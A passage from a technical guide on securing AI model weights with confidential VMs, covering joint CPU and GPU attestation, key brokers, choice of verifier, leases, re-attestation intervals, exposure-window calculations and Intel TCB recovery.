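If every check passes, the broker unwraps the model key and encrypts it with the guest's public key. The host cannot decrypt this reply. If the VM has restarted in the meantime, the guest cannot decrypt it either, because its private key was lost with the old memory. The guest must then start again with a new nonce and key pair.

CENSUS found that after each reboot, the GPU accepts no work, including model weights, until the guest switches it to its "ready" state, but that the attestation report doesn't record this state. A start-up script that made the GPU ready without waiting for a successful check would remove the safeguard. Reviewers should look for this mistake before they approve the guest image.

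The guest then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them, and sends them to the GPU through a buffer that the host can see. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying metadata readable. The paper infers that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, must encrypt the weights on this path, but it could not confirm how CUDA protects them because the relevant software is closed source. An owner therefore has to rely on NVIDIA for that protection.

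The server should accept traffic only after that. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that enforces this order on machines owned by anonymous strangers. The company Manifold Labs encrypts the VM's disk before the hardware owner downloads it. A small program attests the processor early in the boot. If attestation fails, the boot halts and the disk stays locked. The scheduler gives work only to machines that have also passed a later GPU check.

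### What a failed load looks like

The table gives the main check at each step and a typical error. The GPU messages come from NVIDIA, and the policy fields come from Intel. The Azure message comes from a Microsoft guide that covers evidence from the older SGX technology. The message for a refused key comes from Anjuna's *Troubleshooting*, a manual for a commercial key-release product.

| Step | Check | Failure it catches | Typical error |
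|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch weights | The encrypted file is present | Missing file | Storage error before attestation begins |
| Nonce | The evidence contains the current nonce | Replayed evidence, or a nonce that has expired | "Nonce mismatch" |
| Processor evidence | The machine meets the verifier's minimum | Outdated platform | "does not meet the Azure baseline requirements" |
| GPU evidence | The report is readable and debugging is off | Damaged report, or a GPU open to debugging | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-parsed` is false, or `dbgstat` is "enabled" |
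| Certificates | The signatures lead to NVIDIA's root | Counterfeit evidence, or a missing root file | "GPU certificate chain validation failed" |
| Revocation | Every certificate is still good | A device or manifest that NVIDIA no longer supports | `x-nvidia-cert-status` is "revoked" |
| Measurements | The values match the policy | Altered or unapproved software | `measres` is "comparison-fail", or the policy is in `policy_ids_unmatched` |
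| Key release | The broker accepts the verdict and the public key | Unapproved machine, or a substituted key | "Fatal error: attestation failed" |
| Decryption | The weights' authentication tag matches | Altered file or wrong key | Decryption error in the guest |
| Admission | The GPU is ready and the model has loaded | Half-started server | The server stays out of the traffic pool |

Several of these errors can have harmless causes. For a failed certificate chain, NVIDIA first suggests checking whether the file `verifier_device_root.pem` is missing and, if so, reinstalling the software kit. For a nonce mismatch, it suggests trying again. Anjuna's message shows only that the attestation command failed with exit status 1, and the cause may be as simple as a secret that doesn't exist. The broker's log is therefore a better place to start than the guest's.

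On a machine with several GPUs, one can fail attestation while the others pass. In Intel's example, GPU-0 passes, GPU-1 has mismatched measurements, and the overall result is false. Intel suggests that the relying party use the separate results to decide whether to quarantine a GPU. The broker should still withhold the key until the operator has removed the failed GPU from the VM and the machine has attested again, because the guest could otherwise send weights to the failed GPU.

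### Why two valid reports may not describe one machine

Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs the approved confidential VM, but its GPU has debugging switched on. Server B has a GPU in the approved state. The operator obtains processor evidence from A and GPU evidence from B, using the same nonce for both. Both reports are genuine and recent, so a broker that checks them separately will release the key to the VM on A, which may then load the weights into a GPU that the operator can inspect.

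A token that combines the processor and GPU verdicts shows that both reports passed, but it doesn't by itself show that the VM uses that GPU. Intel's composite attestation, for example, collects evidence from the processor and GPU independently, and Intel's description allows the GPU to be "local or remote". Intel checks the processor evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and puts NVIDIA's signed result in its own token.

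The usual remedy is to have the guest collect the GPU evidence first and include it in the hash that the processor signs:

`report data = hash(nonce || public key || GPU evidence)`

Trustee includes a hash of the GPU evidence in the processor's report, so if anyone replaces the GPU report on its way to the broker, the hash no longer matches. Patidar and colleagues describe the same idea as nesting the GPU's attestation within the processor's. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential containers, also puts GPU evidence in a combined report, with the processor as the trust anchor and one service checking both the processor and GPU evidence.

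The hash links a particular GPU report to the guest. Whether that report describes the guest's own GPU depends on the guest's code, so the processor's measurements have to cover the driver and the program that collects the evidence.

In Manifold's system, the broker releases the disk key based only on processor evidence, and the joint check happens after the VM has booted. This is reasonable if the disk holds only an operating system and customers' models arrive later. If an owner stored model weights on the same disk, the key would unlock them before anyone had checked the GPU.

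CENSUS had to link the processor and GPU checks itself because Intel's composite service did not work on Google Cloud during its tests in April 2025. Its server created a certificate for encrypted connections and put the certificate's hash in the processor evidence. The client verified that evidence, connected to the server and confirmed that it presented the same certificate. It then requested the GPU check over that connection and later uploaded its workload the same way. The server generated the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust the server's measured code to ensure that the GPU report was fresh.

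The Internet-Draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) proposes a standard joint result containing an overall claim that secrets stay within the verified components, a temporary key for delivering those secrets, and detailed results for each component. The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check, since the result describes the machine only at the time of collection. It also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which would exclude large models that use those links to spread computation across GPUs.

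For machines with several GPUs, the broker should count distinct devices as well as reports. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, and each result contains a device identifier, `ueid`. The broker can compare these identifiers to catch a machine that submits one healthy GPU's report twice.

### Passport and background check

RFC 9334 describes two ways for a verdict to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a token and presents it to the relying party, as a traveler presents a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the verdict directly. RFC 9334 compares this to an employer contacting an applicant's former employers.

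In the passport model, a machine can reuse one token with several relying parties, which need to understand only the token's format. However, the token can be slightly old, and each relying party has to confirm that whoever presents it also holds the key named in it. In the background-check model, the relying party can issue its own nonce for each decision, but the verifier has to respond every time.

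Cohere's encrypted Model Vault uses both. The relying party is a proxy that runs in the customer's environment, and it releases the customer's prompts rather than a model key. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the method depends on the processor:

| | AMD SEV-SNP deployment | Intel TDX deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Background check | Passport |
| Who checks the processor evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
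| Freshness | A new nonce each time the proxy fetches the encryption key | A token valid for a few minutes |
| Where the policy comes from | Signed releases on GitHub, which the proxy verifies | A policy registered with Intel, whose name and hash appear in the token |
| Result of a mismatch | The proxy refuses the connection | Intel issues no token, and the proxy refuses |

On AMD machines, the proxy is both verifier and relying party, a combination that Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow. It still sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, so the customer depends on one outside verifier. In both deployments, the proxy checks that the signed material covers the public key before using that key to encrypt a prompt. Cohere also answers Kerner's question about when verification happens, since the proxy verifies each session and every response includes a certificate that the customer's software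 can check.

The background-check model is better suited to releasing a model key because one broker usually makes the decision, does so rarely, and can't easily reverse a mistake after the key is released. *Key Broker Service (KBS)*, a guide from the Confidential Containers project, calls this the more straightforward way to configure Trustee. The broker forwards the evidence to the attestation service and releases the secret only after validation. The passport model makes more sense when many services need to accept the same machine.

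### Who should run the verifier

The verifier can belong to the chip maker, the cloud provider, a third party or the model owner. The model owner's choice of verifier affects who can issue a false verdict and whose outage can stop a model from loading.

| Operator | Independence | Effort for the model owner | Exposure to outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Separate from the cloud, but judges its own hardware | Low | Intel's service, NVIDIA's service or both |
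| Cloud provider | Weakest, because the party under suspicion issues the verdict | Lowest | The provider's verifier may fail along with its cloud |
| Third party | Separate from both, but one more company to trust | Moderate | The third party's service and the chip makers' collateral |
| Model owner | Strongest | Highest | The owner's own service and the chip makers' collateral |

Intel's verifier is the easiest independent option. Since June 2025, Intel has offered it free to customers who use TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, but it offers no support to customers elsewhere. A customer can get cryptographic proof that the services producing a token ran unmodified code in Intel's enclaves. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that owners who want stronger assurance have the verifier attest itself first in this way.

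For GPUs, Intel's service depends on NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is down or times out, Intel's returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel recommends that clients retry, and if the nonce has expired, they need a new one. Intel also recommends using an NVIDIA access key in production, because without one NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability and may limit requests.

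A cloud provider's verifier applies the provider's standards as well as the customer's. Microsoft's service, for example, rejects SGX evidence from devices below Azure's own baseline. That helps careless customers, but an owner who wants protection from the provider gains little from a check the provider runs. The evidence may also be incomplete. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that cloud customers often receive guarantees about the platform and its launch state but can see little or none of the code that runs inside the VM. Owners should find out which evidence they can obtain before choosing a cloud.

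Manifold, for example, is a third party that runs the broker for machines other people own. It uses Intel's service to check the processor evidence. Users cannot yet verify a machine independently, which Patidar and colleagues leave to future work, so for now a customer has to trust Manifold's decision.

An owner who wants to avoid these intermediaries can download Intel's collateral and check each quote directly, as CENSUS did with an open-source library. The owner can also run Trustee, but NVIDIA configures it by default to send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, so a self-hosted verifier may still stop working when that service is down. A local GPU verifier doesn't have to call the service for a verdict, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. The operator is also responsible for keeping Trustee available, since NVIDIA's validated configuration doesn't include high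 availability or external key storage.

The chip maker is always part of the chain of trust. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive each processor's certification key and could therefore re-sign altered evidence without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. For a valuable model, a reasonable compromise is for the owner to use the chip makers' verifiers but control the broker, and have the broker compare every token with the underlying evidence and the owner's policy. Owners with enough staff can also check the processor evidence themselves.

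### Where to keep the key

A careful verifier is of little use if an attacker can get the key another way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service.

The most convenient place to keep the model key is the cloud provider's own key-management service, which may already support rules based on attestation. However, an attacker who steals an administrator account can edit the policy to release the key without attestation. The provider could also bypass attestation, since it controls the machines the service runs on. An owner who uses confidential computing because they distrust the provider would still be trusting it with the key.

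A custom service on the owner's machine closes both routes, but the owner has to do the engineering. An error in the code that validates evidence can be as damaging as a stolen account. If the service checks a signature wrongly, an attacker can substitute a malicious image and still pass the check.

The remaining option is to run the key service inside the inference TEE, which would meet RAND's condition on key storage for SL4 and SL5. However, some confidential VMs have neither persistent storage nor a way to recreate a secret after a restart. An enclave that is kept running can hold the key in encrypted memory, but this complicates the engineering, and the owner needs a plan in case it crashes.

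Other designs fall between these options. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the key service in a separate TEE and requires the service and the requesting machine to attest to each other. CENSUS describes a guest that generates its own disk key and uses a virtual TPM to seal the key to the guest's measurements. That guest can restart without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke its access. Since a model owner must be able to refuse a machine, an external broker is usually the better choice.

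Wherever the key service is, the owner should remove approval for an image as soon as it is retired, especially if it had a security flaw. Otherwise an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, since theft of that key would expose them all.

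### Keeping the key service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest "controlled availability", in which the key service stays offline by default and a person or an automated process connects it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An intruder who has found a flaw in the broker or stolen an administrator's account can then reach the service only while it is briefly connected.

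Connecting the key service by hand works best for a model that loads on a few machines at planned times. It works poorly for a service that scales automatically, because a server that crashes at night can't recover until someone connects the key service. Automating the connection avoids this delay, but an attacker who can trigger the automated process can also connect the key service. The owner can leave the verifier online because it doesn't need model keys to evaluate attestation evidence.

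### How long the checks take

Attestation takes up little of a server's startup time. On Intel TDX machines, Yang and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds for the hardware to generate a quote and about 24 milliseconds from request to finished quote, averaged over 20 runs. They excluded the time to send the quote to an outside verifier. Previously reported times were 60 to 110 milliseconds. They attribute the improvement partly to light load, which avoided a queue at the quote-generation service, so a busy host might be slower.

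They also timed how long Confidential Containers took to start a minimal container in its own confidential VM. The average over five runs was 8.85 seconds, most of it spent booting the VM and its kernel. CENSUS needed about 20 minutes to provision its Google Cloud machine, using a script that installed drivers and libraries at first boot.

Yang and colleagues' tests did not include checking a GPU or releasing a model key. Those steps add calls to NVIDIA, the verifier and the broker, so an operator should time them on the actual deployment and set the nonce's lifetime longer than the slowest normal time.

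## Checking again while the model is running

The checks that release a model key cover a machine at one moment, but the speech-recognition server may then serve customers for weeks. Re-attestation means producing and checking new evidence for a machine that is already running. The procedure is much the same as at loading, with a new nonce, a new signature and the current policy. Much of the evidence still concerns how the machine started, which limits what re-attestation can reveal.

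### What a second check can reveal

A confidential VM's launch measurement and the boot entries in its runtime registers stay the same until it shuts down. For these fields, a scheduled check mostly compares old measurements with the current policy and collateral, so an unchanged server can start failing the check.

Other parts of the evidence do follow the running machine:

| Part of the evidence | Can it change while the VM runs? | What a new check can find |
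|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | No | The owner no longer approves this image |
| Runtime registers | Only if software in the guest extends them | Programs or settings that the guest has recorded since boot |
| TDX module version | Yes, if the operator updates the module under a running VM | An update since launch |
| Patch status | Yes, when Intel publishes new data | A flaw that Intel has disclosed since the last check |
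| GPU report | Yes | Firmware, measurements or a debug setting that no longer match the policy |
| Certificate status | Yes, at the vendor | A revoked device or manifest |

Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) lists two version fields for the TDX module, `tdx_tee_tcb_svn` for the version at launch and `tdx_tee_tcb_svn2` for the current one. They differ once the operator has loaded a new module without stopping the VM. A broker that reads only the launch field will then keep assessing the server by a module the server no longer runs. Policies inside Intel's service cannot refer to either field, so the owner's broker has to compare the versions. Intel's sample token contains only the launch field, so the company should confirm that its own machines report both.

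An intruder who gets in through a bug in the inference server may leave every row of the table unchanged, so re-attestation is a poor way to detect intrusions. It is much better at finding machines that no longer comply with policy, which is the more common problem.

The new evidence must also come from the VM that holds the key. Otherwise an operator could keep a second, healthy VM running and answer every later check from there. The guest created a key pair when it loaded the model, so the broker can require each new report to contain a hash of that public key. A decoy running the approved image would report a hash of its own public key, and the broker would detect the mismatch.

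### Measuring programs after start-up

A guest can load a kernel module, start a service or map new executable code long after the owner has approved it. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) argues that launch evidence therefore can't establish the guest's current integrity. The paper distinguishes measurement from enforcement. With measurement alone, an unapproved program runs and the owner learns about it at the next check. Enforcement blocks anything whose hash isn't on an approved list, so it can stop the program before it starts.

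Linux has long had a feature for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and other files as the system loads them. The open-source project Keylime builds a monitoring service on IMA. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), an agent on each machine collects IMA's records and signed quotes from a TPM. A remote verifier evaluates them and sends a revocation notice when a machine fails the evaluation.

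*PRA-TLS* cites experiments that found two problems with this approach. Unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail the check, and five weaknesses let an attacker avoid detection. Generating the policy dynamically reduces both problems. A dedicated inference server should produce fewer false alarms than a general-purpose machine if its image is fixed and automatic updates are off, because its list of expected programs is short and dm-verity already prevents changes to the files on the measured disk.

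IMA is part of the guest's kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel also controls what IMA records. Mao and Chang address this on AMD SEV-SNP, which has four privilege levels inside a confidential VM. Their monitor runs at the highest level and the guest's Linux kernel at a lower one.

The kernel intercepts attempts to start a program, map a library as executable, or make existing memory executable. It passes each request to the monitor, which hashes the file, looks up the hash in a signed policy and allows or denies execution. The monitor also writes the event to a log and extends a register in a virtual TPM. A remote verifier can later replay the log, hashing the entries in order and comparing the result with the signed register value. If someone has deleted or altered an entry, the two won't match.

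This design only partly solves the problem. Code that a program generates in memory has no file to hash, so a policy cannot list it, which matters for inference software that compiles code as it runs. An attacker can also misuse approved code without loading anything new. The prototype also depends on AMD's privilege levels, so the speech company could not use it on its Intel server.

### EnclaveX and the application's own attestation

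*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, in which a Kubernetes cluster administrator uses `kubectl exec` to open a root session inside the confidential VM. If the VM as a whole holds the model key, that administrator can read the key. EnclaveX therefore gives secrets to the application only after the application has attested separately from the VM.

In EnclaveX, the VM and its GPU first attest to a service that runs in its own TEE. The service then issues a signing key to a guest kernel module, which the boot measurements cover. The module hashes the AI application and signs the hash, and the service compares the hash with the owner's policy. If it matches, the service sends the decryption keys to the application. EnclaveX also disables the guest kernel's memory-dumping features, so an administrator with a shell can't simply copy the application's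 memory.

The extra step took very little time in a test by Schambach and colleagues, who ran each type of attestation 100 times on a server with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds. But the test application did nothing except exit, and a real inference server would take longer to hash. The verifier was on the same host, so these times don't include network delays. The researchers also installed the module's signing key by hand, skipped one quote-verification function because the processor was a pre-production model, and ignored GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognize.

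EnclaveX describes its measurements as dynamic, but its workflow checks the application before giving it secrets and sets no schedule for measuring it again. The application's memory is encrypted only by the confidential VM. An attacker who took over the guest's kernel could presumably read the keys and sign whatever hash would pass the service's check. The design is much less useful against such an attacker than against an administrator with a shell.

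### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

Every repeated check depends on knowing when the machine produced its evidence. RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish this.

A nonce requires no clock on the machine. The verifier notes when it sent the number and when it appraised the reply, and the signature cannot be older than the difference. Suppose the speech company's verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and appraises the evidence at 12:00:03. The signature is at most three seconds old. The kernel measurement under that signature may be three weeks old, and the nonce gives no sign of it. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a trusted attester can report how long it has held each value, so that the verifier can add the two:

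`age of a value ≤ (time appraised − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time value recorded)`

A sensible policy applies this limit only to values that ought to be recent. On a server that has run for three weeks, it is normal for the launch measurement to be three weeks old, but a record of running programs that old would be useless.

With timestamps, the machine signs the time along with its claims, so no nonce has to be exchanged. The clock must be trustworthy, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected region, and on a rented machine the operator controls that clock. If the TEE has a trustworthy clock that disagrees with the verifier's, one exchange with a nonce can measure the offset, and timestamps are enough from then on.

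The remaining method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends a new identifier to all parties at regular intervals, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier accepts the current identifier and perhaps a few earlier ones, to allow for slow networks. This is convenient for a large fleet because the verifier doesn't need to store a separate nonce for every machine.

However, the distributor and its network become targets. An attacker who delays identifiers on their way to a verifier can make the verifier accept old evidence from a machine that has since been compromised. Signatures and sequence numbers expose forged, missing or reordered identifiers, but not delayed ones. A model owner with a few dozen servers gains little from epochs and can use nonces throughout.

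Whichever method the owner chooses, the verdict also needs its own time limit. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a relying party must not permit use beyond the period for which it considers the verdict valid. This rule is easy to break by accident. For example, a proxy that checks a five-minute token when a connection opens, and then leaves the connection open all day, in effect accepts that token for a whole day.

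### Polling, events and leases

The simplest way to repeat the check is polling. The verifier sends a nonce regularly, for example every 15 minutes, and raises an alarm if the evidence fails verification. Polling is easy to add to an existing deployment because the serving software doesn't have to change. However, somebody has to act on the alarm. The operator of the host can also block the requests, and a monitoring system that treats missing replies as a network fault will leave the model running.

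Events such as a driver reload, a GPU reset or new data from Intel are also good reasons to check immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled check. When a machine fails a check, Keylime sends revocation notices to other systems. Event-triggered checks speed up the response, but scheduled checks are still needed because some harmful changes produce no event and the host can suppress messages that pass through it.

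A lease is time-limited permission to hold a model key and serve, and it ends unless the machine renews it by re-attesting. Blocking the messages therefore stops the machine from serving, whereas under polling it would keep running by default. RFC 9334 describes a similar hardware mechanism, a watchdog timer in a protected component that forces a reboot if it stops receiving fresh, healthy verdicts. It is meant to counter malware that prevents a device from rebooting to install updates.

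The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) uses a lease. Pogorelec reports that a model's builder can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the runtime must renew its authorization within a configured period or stop serving and wipe the key it holds. The deployment team has to connect these rules to the loop that serves requests and provide a suitable time source.

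That time source matters because the host controls when a VM runs. If the host pauses the VM for an hour and the guest counts only its own running time, the guest will still treat its lease as valid when it resumes, even if it has expired. The broker should therefore record expiry by its own clock, and the guest should renew the lease before serving whenever it can't determine how much time has passed.

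For a valuable model, leases work best as the main method, with events triggering early renewal. Polling is still useful as an independent check that the leases are working.

### Who can enforce a lapsed lease

Wiping the key prevents the guest from decrypting the weights file again, but it does not remove a model that is already loaded. The decrypted weights remain in the GPU's memory, and copies may remain in the confidential VM's memory from loading. The guest can run the model without the key, so the server could keep answering requests until someone stopped it.

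It is hard even to confirm that a key has been wiped from memory. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a state change in Python software cannot prove that a production system has erased the memory. A program can mark a key as deleted while its bytes remain in the language's runtime, a library or an earlier copy.

A more serious difficulty is that the guest enforces its own lease. If an intruder controls the guest, the intruder can delete the code that watches the expiry time, keep a copy of the key and report that serving has stopped. Something outside the guest has to be able to act, and each candidate has a different blind spot:

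| Enforcer | What it can do when a lease lapses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The guest | Stop serving, then erase the key and weights | An intruder controls the guest |
| The key broker | Refuse renewal and withhold further keys | The guest already has the decrypted weights |
| The request router | Stop sending customers' prompts | An intruder copies weights without needing requests |
| The platform operator | Cut the network and destroy the VM | The operator is the attacker, or is slow to respond |

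The guest's own lease helps against a dishonest operator, who controls the network and the power but can't alter approved code inside the VM. If an intruder gets into the guest, the operator can destroy the VM, which makes the processor discard the memory keys. The owner should have both protections, with a contract that obliges the operator to destroy a VM on request and a router that the operator does not run. If the operator and the intruder cooperate, none of these controls can recover the weights.

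### How long a bad machine can keep running

The exposure window is the longest time between a change that ought to stop a server and the moment the server stops. For a change that is visible in the evidence, it is the sum of three delays:

`exposure = check interval + appraisal time + shutdown time`

Suppose the speech company starts a check every 15 minutes, the verifier takes 10 seconds to appraise the evidence, and a shutdown takes 2 minutes. The server produces its evidence for the 9:00:00 check, and just afterwards the GPU's state changes in a way the policy forbids. That check still passes. The next check starts at 9:15:00, the verifier rejects the evidence at 9:15:10, and the server is down at 9:17:10. The window is 17 minutes and 10 seconds.

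The delay before shutdown is longer if the verifier is unreachable. If the company lets a server keep running for 5 minutes while it retries, and the verifier recovers only at 9:20:00, the rejection comes at 9:20:10 and the shutdown finishes at 9:22:10.

A token's lifetime adds to the window in a similar way. Suppose the request router accepts any unexpired token, and tokens last 5 minutes. The server obtains a token at 9:00:00 and changes a moment later. The router accepts the token just before 9:05:00, although the evidence behind it is almost 5 minutes old. The router next checks 15 minutes later, so, as before, the server is down at about 9:22:10. Requiring new evidence with the router's own nonce at each check removes these 5 minutes.

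Revocation by a vendor can take far longer to take effect. If the verifier refreshes its collateral once a day and Intel revokes a certificate just after a refresh, the verifier will use the old list for about 24 hours. The affected server may also pass a check just before the next refresh, which delays detection until the check after that.

| Case | Delays | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Change visible in the evidence | 15 min + 10 s + 2 min | 17 min 10 s |
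| The same, with a 5-minute retry allowance | Add 5 min | 22 min 10 s |
| The same, with 5-minute tokens instead of a retry | Add 5 min | 22 min 10 s |
| Vendor revocation, with collateral cached for 24 hours | Add 24 h to the first case | 24 h 17 min 10 s |
| Vendor revocation, with the cache, retry and tokens together | Add 24 h 10 min to the first case | 24 h 27 min 10 s |

These calculations show where effort is worthwhile. The next table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time, with no allowance for retries and no token reuse.

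| Setting | Visible change | Vendor revocation |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 min 10 s | 24 h 17 min 10 s |
| Appraisal in 1 second | 17 min 1 s | 24 h 17 min 1 s |
| Shutdown in 30 seconds | 15 min 40 s | 24 h 15 min 40 s |
| Checks every 5 minutes | 7 min 10 s | 24 h 7 min 10 s |
| Collateral cached for 1 hour | 17 min 10 s | 1 h 17 min 10 s |

For a visible change, the check interval is by far the largest delay. Tripling the number of checks shortens the window for a revocation by less than 1 percent, while a shorter cache lifetime removes most of it. A faster verifier hardly helps in either case. If the company checked every minute, the window for a visible change would be 3 minutes and 10 seconds. The shutdown would take up 2 minutes of that, so it would be the next delay to reduce.

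The calculation doesn't cover changes that leave no trace in the evidence, for which the window has no upper limit. It also doesn't show that the weights are safe during the window. A 100-gigabyte model takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds to copy over a link of one gigabit per second, and 80 seconds at ten gigabits. An intruder inside the guest could finish copying before the server is stopped, even with checks every minute. Limits on outgoing traffic do more to prevent such theft. Checking more often mainly reduces how long customers send prompts to a machine that no longer meets the policy.

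### When the verifier does not answer

When the verifier is down, an operator has to either stop the model or let it run unchecked. A system that fails closed stops serving when it can't complete a check, so an hour's outage at the verifier can stop every model that depends on it. Allowing time for retries is a compromise, and a convenient way to do it is to make the lease longer than the renewal interval. With a 20-minute lease and a renewal attempt after 15 minutes, the server has 5 minutes to retry before it has to stop.

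The allowance should apply only when no verdict arrives. If the verifier rejects the evidence, the server has failed, and further attempts should not give it more time. The broker must also count the 5 minutes from the first unanswered attempt, so that an operator who blocks the network gains at most 5 minutes. If each retry restarted the count, an operator who expected the next check to fail could keep the server running indefinitely by blocking the network repeatedly.

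Servers that start together will also renew their attestation together, and after an outage they will all retry at once. Adding a random offset to each server's schedule spreads the load. The offset should only make renewals earlier, because delaying them would lengthen the exposure window.

An owner can avoid some outages by running the verifier locally, but it should run on the owner's own systems. A verifier inside the guest is acceptable for the start-up check, when the measured image has just booted, but not for later checks, because an intruder who controls the guest could forge the result.

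A local verifier still needs collateral from the vendors. Schambach and colleagues filled Intel's caching service in advance to keep network delays out of their measurements, and the same service can keep a production verifier working during an outage at Intel. In their experiment, the cache ran on the host. In production, that would let the operator withhold a new revocation list for as long as the verifier accepted the old one, so the owner should run the cache and set a maximum age for the collateral in it.

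Intel's own service makes the opposite tradeoff and always evaluates a machine's patch status against the latest data. An owner who relies on it avoids the stale cache but depends on the service being up. A broker can tell which data the verifier used from the token, which contains hashes of the collateral and the edition number of the patch data (`tcbevaluationdatanumber`, 21 in the sample). The broker can refuse any token based on an edition older than the one it requires. For GPUs, the sample also records that NVIDIA's certificate-status response contained the expected nonce, so the response was not a replay.

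The speech company could combine the two approaches by refreshing its collateral every hour and using a copy up to 24 hours old only while a vendor is unreachable. On an ordinary day, a revocation would stop the server within 1 hour, 17 minutes and 10 seconds. The 24-hour figure would apply only during a long vendor outage, and the company would know it was running on old data.

Certificate expiry dates make some failures predictable. In Intel's sample token, the certificate for the GPU's VBIOS manifest expires on 17 October 2027 and the one for the driver manifest on 8 December 2027. Unless NVIDIA renews them, a machine that passed before the expiry date will fail after it, even if its hardware and software haven't changed. The company should record the expiry dates for the VBIOS and driver versions it has approved.

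### Published lifetimes and the choice of interval

Vendors' documents are more specific about how long a verdict lasts than about how often to request a new one. Operators should check the `iat` (issue time) and `exp` (expiry time) fields in the tokens their own deployment receives, because Intel doesn't state that the 300-second lifetime in its sample token is the default. Cohere's short-lived tokens and fresh nonces protect a customer's session but don't set a schedule for renewing permission to hold a model key. In WCM, whoever configures the deployment chooses the renewal period.

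A token's lifetime doesn't determine how often the broker checks the server. If the broker reads a five-minute token only when the model is loaded, the model may run for months on an expired attestation result. Anyone assessing a deployment should ask how long the token lasts, how often the broker checks for a new one, and what happens to a running server when its token expires.

The time attestation takes is unlikely to determine how often to check. At the 1.16 seconds that Schambach and colleagues measured for a VM and one GPU, a check every 15 minutes would occupy about 0.13 percent of the time, and a check every minute about 2 percent. Real checks will be slower because they involve more GPUs, a distant verifier and none of the shortcuts in that test. More frequent checks also send more requests to Intel's and NVIDIA's services and create more chances for a brief network fault to use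 up the retry allowance.

The speech company could reasonably start by checking every 15 minutes and immediately after any driver or GPU event, and refreshing collateral hourly. If the model were valuable enough to justify a 5-minute interval, the company should first reconsider the 5-minute retry allowance. With both, the window for a visible change would be 12 minutes and 10 seconds, including 5 minutes from the interval and 5 from the allowance.

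## Patching firmware, drivers and guest images

Sooner or later, a patch will make the speech-recognition server fail attestation. If the company has restarted it with a new kernel, the server reports a hash that isn't in the policy, and it will keep failing until someone updates the policy. If Intel has announced a flaw in the server's firmware, the server fails even though it reports the same values as the day before. Someone then has to install the fixed firmware or decide to tolerate the old version temporarily.

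Comparing the rejected evidence with the last evidence that passed usually shows which of these has happened. If a measurement or version number differs, something on the machine has changed. If only the nonce and signature differ, the cause is in the collateral or the policy.

### Intel's TCB recovery

In a TCB recovery, Intel declares a new required patch level after fixing a flaw. Until it does, attestation can't distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. For example, an Intel advisory about Xeon 6 processors offers new microcode but describes the TCB recovery as "planned".

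Intel numbers these events. It published TCB-R 20 on 12 August 2025 and TCB-R 21, which affects only TDX, on 10 February 2026. Each recovery brings new patch-level data, and the verifier compares it with the version numbers in the evidence. Intel defines six possible results:

| Status | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| `UpToDate` | Fully patched, and no known advisories apply | Accept |
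| `SWHardeningNeeded` | Fully patched, but some flaws need changes to the guest's software | Accept once the guest image includes the changes |
| `ConfigurationNeeded` | Fully patched, but some flaws need changes to hardware settings | Ask the operator to change the settings |
| `ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded` | Both kinds of change are needed | Make both changes |
| `OutOfDate` | Patches from the latest recovery are missing | Patch, or apply a grace period |
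| `OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded` | Patches are missing and hardware settings need changing | Patch and change the settings |

How much a recovery disrupts running models depends on the component that needs fixing. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the work for each processor family:

| Component | What the operator has to do | Can VMs keep running? |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | Load a new module | Yes, if the host software supports it |
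| Microcode that the operating system can load | Load it on the running host | Yes, if the host software supports it |
| Microcode that only the BIOS can load | Install a new BIOS and restart | No |
| Authenticated code module, a signed part of the BIOS | Install a new BIOS and do a cold reset | No |

On fifth-generation Xeon processors, TCB-R 20 required a new BIOS and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, while TCB-R 21 requires only version 1.5.24 of the module. TCB-R 21 followed a joint review of TDX by Google and Intel in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the review.

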